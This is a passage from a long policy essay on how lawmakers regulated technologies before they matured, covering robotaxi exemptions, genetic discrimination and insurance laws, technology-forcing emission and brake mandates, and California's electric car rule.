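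The failure mattered less than either side expected. Waymo's current cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so the company has built the largest American fleet without this exemption, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes. The 2017 bills were based on a forecast that manufacturers would soon want to build tens of thousands of cars a year without standard controls, but no company was close to doing so. Still, the cap probably discouraged unusual designs, and General Motors asked for an exemption in 2018 and 2022 without getting one.

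Cars without standard controls have now arrived. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Amazon's Zoox an exemption for 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may not sell them to the public and must file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA can adjust its oversight as the technology changes. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) objects that officials may end up fitting national standards to one company's product. That is a real risk, but the exemption's conditions can be adjusted, unlike those in the computer and biometrics rules.

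Tesla certified, without asking regulators first, that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin in September, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car. The case is therefore a practical test of Smith's principle that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted.

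NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars built only for automated driving. It still has no standard for how well an automated car must drive, and has just started a three-year project to develop one.

Congress has come closest to agreement on trucks. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62–2 for a transportation bill that would require manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also require remote drivers to hold the proper license, be in the United States, and count their monitoring time toward the legal limit on driving hours (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). In November campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

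### Robotaxi fleets and their safety in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in 15 American metropolitan areas in October 2026. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company aimed to have 8,000 by the end of 2026.

The safety record looks good so far. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of it. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the advantage has held as the fleet has added about 50 million miles a quarter.

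Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and 39,345 people died on the roads in 2024, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be two or three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars now drive in a year, too few for a reliable comparison.

Robotaxis also cause trouble that a single privately owned car would not. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights. They could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that the replies came late. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city also complains of traffic jams on July 4, 2026. When police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had nobody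 to ticket. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of the violation to the company.

*DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill in Washington, DC, that would cap each operator's fleet at 200 cars and let the city set how many cars each remote worker may handle. Letting officials change that ratio was sensible, because a fixed one would have gone out of date as cars came to need less help. The bill stalled in committee in November amid arguments over jobs and public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026).

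## Did genetic discrimination laws fit the tests that arrived?

In the 1990s many geneticists expected that cheap DNA tests would soon tell healthy people which common diseases they were likely to get. Patients' groups and lawmakers worried that employers would use the tests to turn away workers who might fall ill, and that insurers would refuse to cover them or charge them more. The American law that followed in 2008 was unusual for a civil rights law. According to *The law of genetic privacy*, Congress wanted to prevent discrimination that people feared but that had not been well documented.

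The tests did become cheap, but for most common diseases they still predict only modestly.

### What could the tests predict?

The best-known forecast came from Francis Collins, who led the American government's work on the Human Genome Project. In his lecture *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), he imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, has 15 genetic tests from one cheek swab. A week later he learns that his lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70 percent, or 2.5 times the usual risk, and that his risk of lung cancer is 40 percent, or six times the usual risk. His doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes, and John decides to quit smoking because of the results. Three of the genes in the example were hypothetical.

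The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called the scenario optimistic in a published reply. It pointed out that hardly anyone was funding the studies that would supply the necessary data.

Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reviewed a list of predictions for 2010 that he had made around 2000 and judged that all of them had come true, with caveats. But the list, which included predictive tests for a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and an American ban on genetic discrimination, was much easier to satisfy than John's visit to the doctor. The cost of sequencing DNA had fallen about 14,000-fold in a decade, yet Collins wrote that the ability to make meaningful predictions about common diseases was "still quite limited." Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't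 come true*, assessed the predictions in his 1999 lecture instead and concluded that they had failed.

Genetic tests predict disease best when one gene accounts for most of the risk. Nearly everyone with the full Huntington's disease mutation develops the disease if they live long enough. About 70 percent of women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation get breast cancer by age 80, compared with about 13 percent of all American women over a lifetime. Some single-gene tests are less informative. Collins himself noted in 1999 that people with the main mutation for hemochromatosis, an iron disorder, could have anything from no symptoms to severe organ damage.

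Heart disease and most cancers depend on many genetic variants with small effects, as well as on diet, smoking and luck. Researchers add these small effects into a "polygenic score." Amit Khera and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 8 percent of people had scores that put them at at least three times the usual risk of coronary artery disease. John's heart disease result was therefore realistic for a minority of people, but his lung cancer result was not, because the gene in the example turned out to have little effect on that disease.

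### What the American law covers

Congresswoman Louise Slaughter introduced the first genetic discrimination bill in 1995. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *U.S. Public Opinion on Uses of Genetic Information and Genetic Discrimination* (2007), 92 percent of Americans worried that someone could use their genetic information to harm them, and three in four wanted a law. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) almost unanimously in 2008.

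Supporters of these laws had few real cases to point to, and they cited two employers repeatedly. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a government research center in California, had tested its workers' blood and urine for syphilis and pregnancy, and Black workers' blood for the sickle cell trait, without telling them. In *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory* (1998), a federal appeals court let the workers sue. The railroad Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly tested workers for a rare inherited nerve condition after they reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist injury. Each employer settled for about $2.2 million.

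Neither case looked much like the forecast. Supporters of the law feared that accurate tests would tempt employers to discriminate, but these employers had used tests that predicted almost nothing about a worker's future. Most people with the sickle cell trait are healthy, and the nerve condition is far too rare to explain many wrist injuries. Genetic discrimination therefore remains a risk even when the tests are weak.

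GINA bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also bars employers with at least 15 workers from using it in hiring, firing, pay or promotion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment rules, says employers may not even obtain genetic information, with six narrow exceptions. Genetic information includes the medical history of a worker's relatives, so an employer that asks applicants whether their parents had cancer is probably breaking the law.

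The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Life insurers argued that they must base each policy's price on the customer's chance of dying, and that people with a bad test result would otherwise buy large policies at ordinary prices. Health insurance also seemed more necessary, and even the narrower bill took 13 years to pass. A few states have since gone further, including Florida, which barred all three kinds of insurer from using genetic test results in 2020.

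GINA also stops protecting people from health insurers once a genetic risk becomes a disease. The Affordable Care Act closed most of that gap in 2014 by barring most health insurers from refusing sick people or charging them more. That law did not depend on any forecast about genetics, and it made GINA's health insurance provisions much less important.

### Why have there been so few complaints?

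Workers who think an employer has violated GINA must normally complain to the EEOC before they can sue. The figures below count every complaint that included a GINA claim, even if it was mainly about something else. They come from *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine* (Green, Lautenbach and McGuire, 2015), Insurance Journal (2016), the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) and Lathrop GPM's *EEOC FY2022 statistics released*.

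| Fiscal year | Complaints under GINA | Share of all complaints to the EEOC |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 333 | 0.4% |
| 2015 | 257 | 0.3% |
| 2016 | 238 | 0.3% |
| 2017 | 206 | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 220 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 209 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 440 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 444 | 0.6% |

The pandemic may explain the jump in 2020, because employers began asking workers whether anyone in their family was ill. From 2016 to 2020 the EEOC closed about 1,350 of these complaints. Roughly a fifth ended in a settlement or another result in the worker's favor, and the workers received $2.8 million in total.

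The first GINA case to reach a jury, *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), concerned DNA tests used to identify a culprit. Someone kept leaving feces in the company's grocery warehouse near Atlanta, and the company asked two workers for cheek swabs to compare their DNA with that in the feces. Neither matched. The judge ruled that GINA covers any genetic test an employer requests, even one that reveals nothing about health. The jury awarded the men more than $2.2 million, which the judge cut to $600,000 because of a legal cap on damages.

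Complaints of genetic discrimination were rare even before GINA. The EEOC had decided in the 1990s that an older disability law already covered such discrimination, and in 1999 Collins reported that nobody had yet brought the agency a claim. GINA's supporters can plausibly argue that complaints are rare now because employers know that testing is illegal and their lawyers tell them not to do it. But the law cannot have caused a drop from zero, although workers in the 1990s may not have known that they could complain.

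The threat may have been smaller than people feared. Most American workers change jobs every few years, so an employer gains little from predicting a worker's heart attack at 60, especially with a weak test. Some employers now pay for genetic tests as a voluntary benefit, to help their workers avoid disease. *Workplace genetic testing* counts at least 12 companies selling such programs, though few employers have signed up so far.

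Life insurance is a useful comparison because American law mostly still allows life insurers to use genetic test results. In *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* (Cherny, Langas and colleagues, 2025), 21 percent of 121 genetic counselors surveyed said a life insurer had turned down at least one of their patients because of a test. PPS Mutual (2026), an Australian insurer, describes a woman with a BRCA mutation whose insurer charged her more and refused to cover cancer even though she had had surgery to reduce her risk. The fear of genetic discrimination was therefore well founded for life insurance, where a company takes on the risk of one person's health for many years, but it was probably exaggerated for jobs.

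A Canadian survey done before Canada had a genetic discrimination law supports the same distinction. In 2009 Yvonne Bombard and colleagues published the answers of 233 people with a family history of Huntington's disease. Forty percent said they had experienced discrimination, with 29 percent reporting it from insurers and only 7 percent at work. Those who reported discrimination mostly attributed it to their family history rather than a test result.

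But some violations clearly go unreported. A rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, and few people know the law well enough to recognize a violation. Even among primary care doctors, only 4 percent said they knew GINA very well and a third knew nothing about it, according to *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing*. In Illinois, many more alleged violations came to light once lawyers had a reason to look for them. The state's genetic privacy law has long let people sue for at least $2,500 per violation, but it was little used until 2023, when lawyers filed dozens of suits under it following the success of suits under the state's biometrics act. Most accused employers of asking applicants about their relatives' illnesses. Such questions seem to be common, but the suits are not evidence that many people lost jobs because of their genes.

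### Did the law calm people's fears?

Congress also wanted GINA to reassure people so that they would take useful tests and join research studies. The record on this aim is poor. In the survey by Cherny and colleagues, 77 percent of counselors (83 percent in the United States and 63 percent elsewhere) had seen at least one patient refuse a test because of worries about life insurance. These are percentages of counselors, so the share of patients who refuse could be quite small. Only about a third of eligible counselors responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. But the survey cites an earlier study of cancer patients in which fear of insurance discrimination was the second most common reason for declining a test.

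GINA does not cover life insurance, so it could hardly have removed fears of discrimination by life insurers, and people who have those fears understand the law correctly. In the primary care study, 92 percent of doctors were concerned about life insurers, but 60 percent were also concerned about health insurers, which the law does cover.

### How other countries limited life insurers

Britain, Canada and Australia went straight to the kind of insurance that Congress left out. Each chose a different legal tool.

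| Country | What life insurers may not do | What they may still use | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, agreement since 2001 | Ask for predictive test results, except for Huntington's disease on policies above £500,000 | Family history and diagnosed illness | Reviews every three years |
| Canada, law of 2017 | Require a test or its results, or use results without written consent | Family history and diagnosed illness | Parliament must amend it |
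| Australia, law in force since October 2026 | Seek or use genetic test information, unless the customer volunteers it and it does no harm to their application | Diagnosed illness in the customer or relatives | Reviews every five years, and regulations can adjust the definitions |

The British rule is an agreement between the government and the insurance industry, and Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* describes Britain as still relying largely on that voluntary code. The exception covers only one test, which predicts its disease extremely well. If another test became equally good, the industry could apply to add it, so nobody had to forecast in 2001 which tests would matter. The money limit has worked less well over time because it has stayed at £500,000 since 2001, while inflation has nearly halved its value.

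Canada made it a crime to demand a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of any contract. Offenders face up to five years in prison. Provinces normally regulate insurance, so the federal Parliament used its power over criminal law, against the advice of the justice minister. Quebec's Court of Appeal found the main provisions unconstitutional in 2018, but the Supreme Court upheld them 5–4 in July 2020.

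The law does not seem to have reassured many Canadians. While the case was in court, many women answered "I don't know" to all nine legal questions in the survey behind *Risk-Stratified Approach to Breast Cancer Screening in Canada*. Several years later, *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification* still described the law's scope as uncertain. The 3,055 women in its survey had little confidence that the law would protect them from life insurers. Research cited by Cherny and colleagues found that Canadian insurers changed their consent forms and definitions after 2017, but could still get around the law by asking about family history.

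In 2019, Australia's insurers adopted their own partial moratorium on using genetic test results, but researchers found that it did not calm people's fears. A statutory ban took effect on October 8, 2026. Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) describes the statute as a clear break with self-regulation. The financial regulator ASIC enforces the ban, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). The Law Society Journal's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* reports that supporters hope the ban will also help medical research, which needs volunteers who aren't afraid of their own results.

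The Australian drafters tried hard to cover tests that nobody sells yet. The definition in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) includes DNA tests and the analysis of proteins and other substances in the body to predict future disease. Read literally, it might include an ordinary cholesterol test. Ministers can correct such problems by regulation, and each five-yearly review must look for unintended consequences. Combining a broad definition with a quick way to adjust it is the best answer in these laws to uncertainty about future tests.

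All three countries still let insurers ask about illness in the family. Someone whose mother had Huntington's disease may therefore pay more without taking a test. A test showing that they did not inherit the mutation can help them, which is why the Australian law lets customers choose to disclose favourable results.

### Would people who know their risk buy more insurance?

Insurers made an opposite forecast about the same tests. If customers know their risk and the company does not, people at high risk will buy more insurance at the ordinary price, which economists call "adverse selection." Claims then rise, the company raises its prices, and some people at low risk drop their policies, which pushes prices up again.

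The strongest evidence comes from Huntington's disease, which leads to years of expensive care. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that people carrying the mutation were up to five times as likely as other Americans to own long-term care insurance. A smaller study suggests that the problem extends to Alzheimer's disease. Cathleen Zick and colleagues (2005) followed 148 people in a trial of a test for APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk. Those who learned they had the variant were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who received no result.

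But the effect on an insurer depends on how many such customers there are. About one person in 10,000 carries the Huntington's mutation, so if carriers are five times as likely to buy, they make up about five in 10,000 customers. Suppose each carrier claims ten times as much as the average customer:

extra claims = 5 ÷ 10,000 × (10 − 1) = 0.45 percent

An insurer can absorb that easily. APOE4 is harder to absorb because about a quarter of people carry at least one copy. Long-term care insurers therefore have a much better case than most life insurers for seeing test results. An earlier study by Zick and colleagues found that women who tested positive for a BRCA1 mutation did not buy more life insurance than untested women.

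The Canadian Institute of Actuaries published a far more pessimistic model in 2014. Assuming that testing would become widespread and that people with bad results would buy very large policies, the institute estimated that a ban would raise claims on new term life policies by 36 percent for men and 58 percent for women. Nothing on that scale seems to have happened in Canada since 2017, but life insurance claims can take decades to arrive, so it is too early to rule out a smaller effect.

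Insurers and their critics both expected genetic tests to predict common diseases well. The tests predicted them less well than expected, so both sides had exaggerated the near-term danger. If polygenic scores improve a lot, life insurers will have more reason to want the results and their customers will have more reason to hide them. Scheduled reviews, as in Britain and Australia, would then be much more useful than they have been so far.

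### The DNA databases that the laws missed

Drafters in the 1990s pictured a doctor ordering a test and an employer or insurer getting the result. They did not foresee that millions of people would mail their saliva to a company out of curiosity about their ancestors. By 2025, 23andMe, the largest health-testing company of this kind, had about 15 million customers. GINA limits what employers and health insurers may do with genetic information, but it does not regulate how a consumer company protects its database or who may buy it. Federal medical privacy rules mostly do not apply to such companies either.

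A 2023 breach at 23andMe caused a form of genetic harm that had little to do with predicting disease. Hackers got into about 14,000 accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. A feature that matched customers with their relatives then gave them access to information on about 6.9 million people. They offered some of it for sale, including lists of customers with Jewish or Chinese ancestry.

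23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers worried that their data would be sold, as Pay By Touch's customers in Illinois had 17 years earlier. About 1.9 million of them asked the company to delete their data. More than two dozen states went to court to stop it from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. A judge still approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policies.

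In 2018 Californian detectives found another use for consumer DNA when they identified a serial killer by uploading DNA from a crime scene to genealogy websites and tracing his distant relatives. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a database of 1.3 million people could lead to a third cousin or closer relative for about 60 percent of Americans of European descent. More than ten states have since passed laws that require consumer testing companies to get customers' consent before sharing their data. The companies do not have to get consent from a customer's cousins, who share some of the same DNA.

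## What happened when laws demanded performance nobody had reached?

Legislators wrote the genetic discrimination laws to prepare for tests that scientists were already developing. Legislators who pass a performance mandate are instead trying to get a technology developed. They set a required result and a deadline, and leave companies to work out how to meet them.

Laws that demand performance nobody has reached are usually called "technology forcing." The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) limits the term to performance that engineers have already shown to be feasible in experiments. Whoever writes such a law is forecasting that companies can move from experiments to mass production by the deadline if they have to.

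### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require pollution controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until someone had perfected a device and put it on the market. The first federal limits also had to stay within existing technology, which improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

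Congress reversed that approach in December 1970 by ordering 90 percent cuts in cars' emissions of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides a year later. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said that industries would have to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time." Companies faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits. They could get one extra year to comply if they had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available.

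They got much more than a year. The figures below, in grams per mile, come from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air regulator.

| Pollutant | Original limit | Actual limit that year | When the original limit took effect nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
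| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, though about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars had waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

The mandate did not meet its goals on schedule, but even the looser 1975 limits were about half those of 1974 and about 83 percent below the emissions of a car without controls. To meet them, most manufacturers added a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into harmless gases. No 1974 models had one, according to the National Research Council, but about 81 percent of 1975 models did. By 1981 most new cars had a "three-way" converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides.

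Lead ruins catalytic converters, so cars that had them needed unleaded gasoline. EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change* credits the switch to unleaded with dramatically reducing lead in the air. Congress had not been aiming for this large benefit when it set the exhaust limits.

The mandate was probably the main reason cars got catalytic converters. Converters cost money and didn't benefit the driver, so carmakers had little commercial reason to install them, and European governments waited until such devices had succeeded in the United States before requiring them. Chen and colleagues estimated that emission controls added roughly $875 to $1,350, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of a 1981 car, and found only a minor effect on total car sales. Before new limits took effect, regulators had usually underestimated the cost of meeting them,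 while carmakers had usually overestimated it by a larger margin.

### Who has to prove a forecast?

The first delay resulted from a lawsuit. In the spring of 1972 carmakers asked for the extra year, and William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused, though he had little evidence that they could comply. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the 1975 limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the controls had to last. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to follow the industry's progress, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

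The EPA filled the gap with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor, which allows for wear. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner as they aged, and it never explained why. The academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which is within the limit of 0.41, while the academy's would predict 0.75, which is over it. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of converter, so the EPA took the emissions of General Motors' cars without converters and calculated how clean they would be with a converter that had worked mainly on Fords.

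The federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, agreed that the EPA could count on improvements engineers had not made yet, but he split the burden of proof. Because the companies had the data, they had to show from their own tests that they could not comply. Once they had done so, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable.

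Leventhal also compared the harm each possible mistake would do. An EPA official had argued that refusing the extra year was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the limits in 1975 if nobody could meet them, but could hardly take back a needless delay. Leventhal thought this overlooked Ford, which was ahead of General Motors. Everyone knew that the government would never shut down a major carmaker, so if one company failed, officials would probably relax the limit to what that company could manage. Ford would by then have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse, and it would lose customers for having obeyed. Another year of the old limits, by contrast, would do fairly little harm, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. He concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was the greater risk, and this was one reason he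 demanded so much of the EPA's forecast.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let the companies and other experts challenge its method before it decided. Requiring such a procedure seems a better use of a court's abilities, although Leventhal found real weaknesses in the forecast.

In April 1973 the EPA granted automakers a one-year delay and set looser limits, so nobody found out whether its prediction for 1975 was right. California applied the 0.41 gram-per-mile limit on hydrocarbons to 1977 models, three years before the rest of the country. The technology was evidently ready sooner than the national delays suggest, but perhaps not as soon as Ruckelshaus had predicted.

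### The truck brakes that failed on the road

Heavy trucks need much more room to stop than cars do. In 1970 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, proposed that from January 1972, new trucks would have to stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA didn't specify how, but manufacturers needed far stronger brakes. Because strong brakes tend to lock the wheels, in practice they also needed anti-lock devices, which used a small computer on each axle to sense when a wheel was about to lock and briefly release the brake.

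NHTSA postponed the deadline three times and raised the distance to 258 feet before the standard took effect for trucks in March 1975. A year later it allowed 293 feet, 35 percent more than it had first proposed.

The anti-lock devices had worked well enough in early trials, but the mass-produced ones often failed. Radio signals could disrupt them and make the brakes fail without warning. Warning lights came on for no reason, and some drivers disconnected them. The trucking company Consolidated Freightways checked some of its trailers and found that 65 percent of the devices were malfunctioning. General Motors did its own check and found 59 percent out of order, and Consolidated found 48 percent in a second check in 1976. The samples were small. A broken device was dangerous because the new front brakes could then lock the wheels and send the truck into a skid.

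Truck makers and trucking companies sued, and in 1978 the federal appeals court in San Francisco struck down part of the standard. Judge Ely (1978), in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, accepted that trucks needed better brakes but objected that NHTSA had hardly tested the new ones. It had relied mostly on manufacturers' assurances and the lack of accident reports before the deadline, and tested only three vehicles afterwards, despite the complaints. He ruled that the new trucks might well be more dangerous than the old ones, and that NHTSA could not require anti-lock devices until it had convincing evidence that they were reliable in everyday use. The rest of the standard survived, as Levin (1978) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer company.

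Before trying again, NHTSA followed about 200 trucks with newer anti-lock brakes in ordinary service. According to NTEA's *Air Brake Systems*, NHTSA then required the devices on new tractors (the front units that pull trailers) from March 1997, and on trailers, buses and other heavy trucks with air brakes a year later. NHTSA had been right in the 1970s that the devices would make trucks safer, but wrong about how soon factories could make reliable ones, and drivers bore the risk of that mistake.

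### What must an agency show?

Despite such failures, the Washington appeals court still allowed long-range forecasts and set out what a good one needs. In 1980 the EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile, starting with the 1985 model year. It was counting on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The most durable one so far had lasted 12,800 miles, about a quarter of the required distance. General Motors argued that nobody could yet say when a working version would exist.

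Judge Mikva (1981), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld the limit. If judges demanded as much certainty about future technology as about existing technology, he reasoned, the EPA could never set a limit until the technology was already available. He required it to do three things:

1. Answer any theoretical objections to the technology.
2. Identify the major steps that engineers still have to complete.
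3. Give plausible reasons for believing that they can complete each step in time.

The EPA had done all three. Everyone accepted that a trap-oxidizer could work in principle. Engineers still had to find a durable filter material, choose a way to burn the soot, and build a control to start the burning automatically. They had made quick progress in the previous 18 months, and General Motors itself had said production for 1985 was possible.

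Mikva could be more lenient toward the EPA than Leventhal because the carmakers had four or five years left. If development went badly, the EPA could relax the limit before anyone had equipped a factory, so companies that were ahead would not be put at a disadvantage. In Leventhal's 1973 case, the deadline was close and the EPA had been explaining away test results that showed failure.

A forecast can pass Mikva's test and still be wrong. In 1984 the EPA postponed the soot limit by two years.

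The truck brake rule relied on a weaker forecast. If NHTSA had faced the test in late 1974, a few months before the deadline for trucks, it could easily have answered the theoretical objections, because aircraft and some cars already used anti-lock brakes and some trucks could already stop within the required distance.

NHTSA would have struggled to identify the remaining steps. Engineers still had to shield the electronics from radio signals, make thousands of brakes that performed alike, and keep a truck controllable when its anti-lock device failed. NHTSA had called the required stopping distances "well within the state of the art," so it was not treating these as unsolved problems. It also had poor reasons for expecting success in time. It cited millions of miles of use with few malfunctions, but those figures came from the devices' manufacturers, and truck makers were already warning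 that the devices were unreliable.

The standard would probably have failed the test on the second and third points. But the list of steps is easy to write in hindsight, and even a careful agency might have missed the radio interference, which nobody had anticipated. Trials in working fleets can expose such unforeseen problems, and they would have cost far less than adding $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of every truck, as the devices did.

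### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered large carmakers to start selling cars that produce no exhaust. At the time that meant battery cars, which hardly anyone sold. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, call the rule arguably one of the most daring air quality policies ever adopted. The board spent the next 13 years relaxing it. The table draws on the board's fact sheet *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) and Automotive Fleet (2003).

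| Decision | What large carmakers had to sell |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 percent zero-emission vehicles in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003 |
| 1996 | None before 2003, then 10 percent |
| 1998 | 10 percent in 2003, with partial credit for extremely clean gasoline cars |
| 2001 | 2 percent true zero-emission vehicles in 2003 |
| 2003 | No quota of battery cars, with hybrids and fuel-cell cars accepted instead from 2005 |

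Batteries were still too expensive and gave cars too little range. In exchange for the 1996 delay, the seven largest carmakers promised to continue battery research and put a set number of advanced battery cars on the road. General Motors leased its EV1 from 1996 and Honda its EV Plus from 1997, both in small numbers. In 2002 General Motors and DaimlerChrysler, with the Justice Department's support, persuaded a federal judge to block the rule. At the start of 2003 the board expected that carmakers might have to supply as few as 4,650 zero-emission vehicles once the case was over, compared with the about 100,000 it had envisioned in 1990.

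Catalytic converters had been easier to require. A converter is one part in an otherwise ordinary car, and buyers hardly had to think about it. To meet the California quota, a carmaker had to persuade one customer in ten to buy an electric car, which had a shorter range and few places to charge. The board was therefore forecasting what customers would want as well as what engineers could build.

Plug-in cars, including plug-in hybrids, first passed 10 percent of new sales in California in 2021, 18 years after the mandate's original deadline. Companies had developed the lithium-ion batteries that made this possible largely for phones and laptops, rather than to meet the mandate. But the mandate survived long enough to help the carmakers that used them. Under the revised rule, a company that sold more electric cars than required could sell credits to companies that sold too few. In early 2013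 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after earning $68 million from these credits. Automotive Fleet lists ten other states that adopted the mandate. In 2012 Governor Jerry Brown set a goal of 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles in California by 2025, and the state reached it two years early.

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues that how regulators carry out a mandate strongly affects which technologies develop and spread. California's experience fits that view. The board rewrote the rule but kept the goal, which limited the damage from a bad forecast and left a mandate in place when the batteries improved. But the repeated retreats also taught carmakers that lawsuits and complaints could win a delay.

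By 2026 the threat to the mandate was legal. In 2022 the board required every new car sold in California from 2035 to be a zero-emission vehicle or a plug-in hybrid. The state needs a waiver from the EPA to set its own limits on car emissions. Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver for this rule in June 2025, and California sued the same day.

The EPA then moved to send four more waivers to Congress. If the plan succeeded, California could not regulate any tailpipe emissions for an indefinite period, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the plan, finding that California was likely to win. According to Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, the dispute is over whether a waiver is a "rule," which Congress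 can cancel under a special procedure, or an order, which it generally can't.

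## What happened when limits were set years before anyone could reach them?

California's electric car mandate ran into trouble because companies could not yet do what the state demanded. A ban written equally early is easier to obey at first, because people can carry on as before. It is tested later, when someone becomes able to do what it forbids and has a reason to.

Since 1990, British law has forbidden growing human embryos in the laboratory past day 14. At the time, scientists could keep them alive for less than a week. In 1899 governments agreed to ban bombing from balloons, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons. The US government is now ordering its agencies to replace encryption that no existing computer can break, because a future quantum computer probably could.

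### Why 14 days?

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee concluded that an embryo deserves some legal protection, but not absolute protection.

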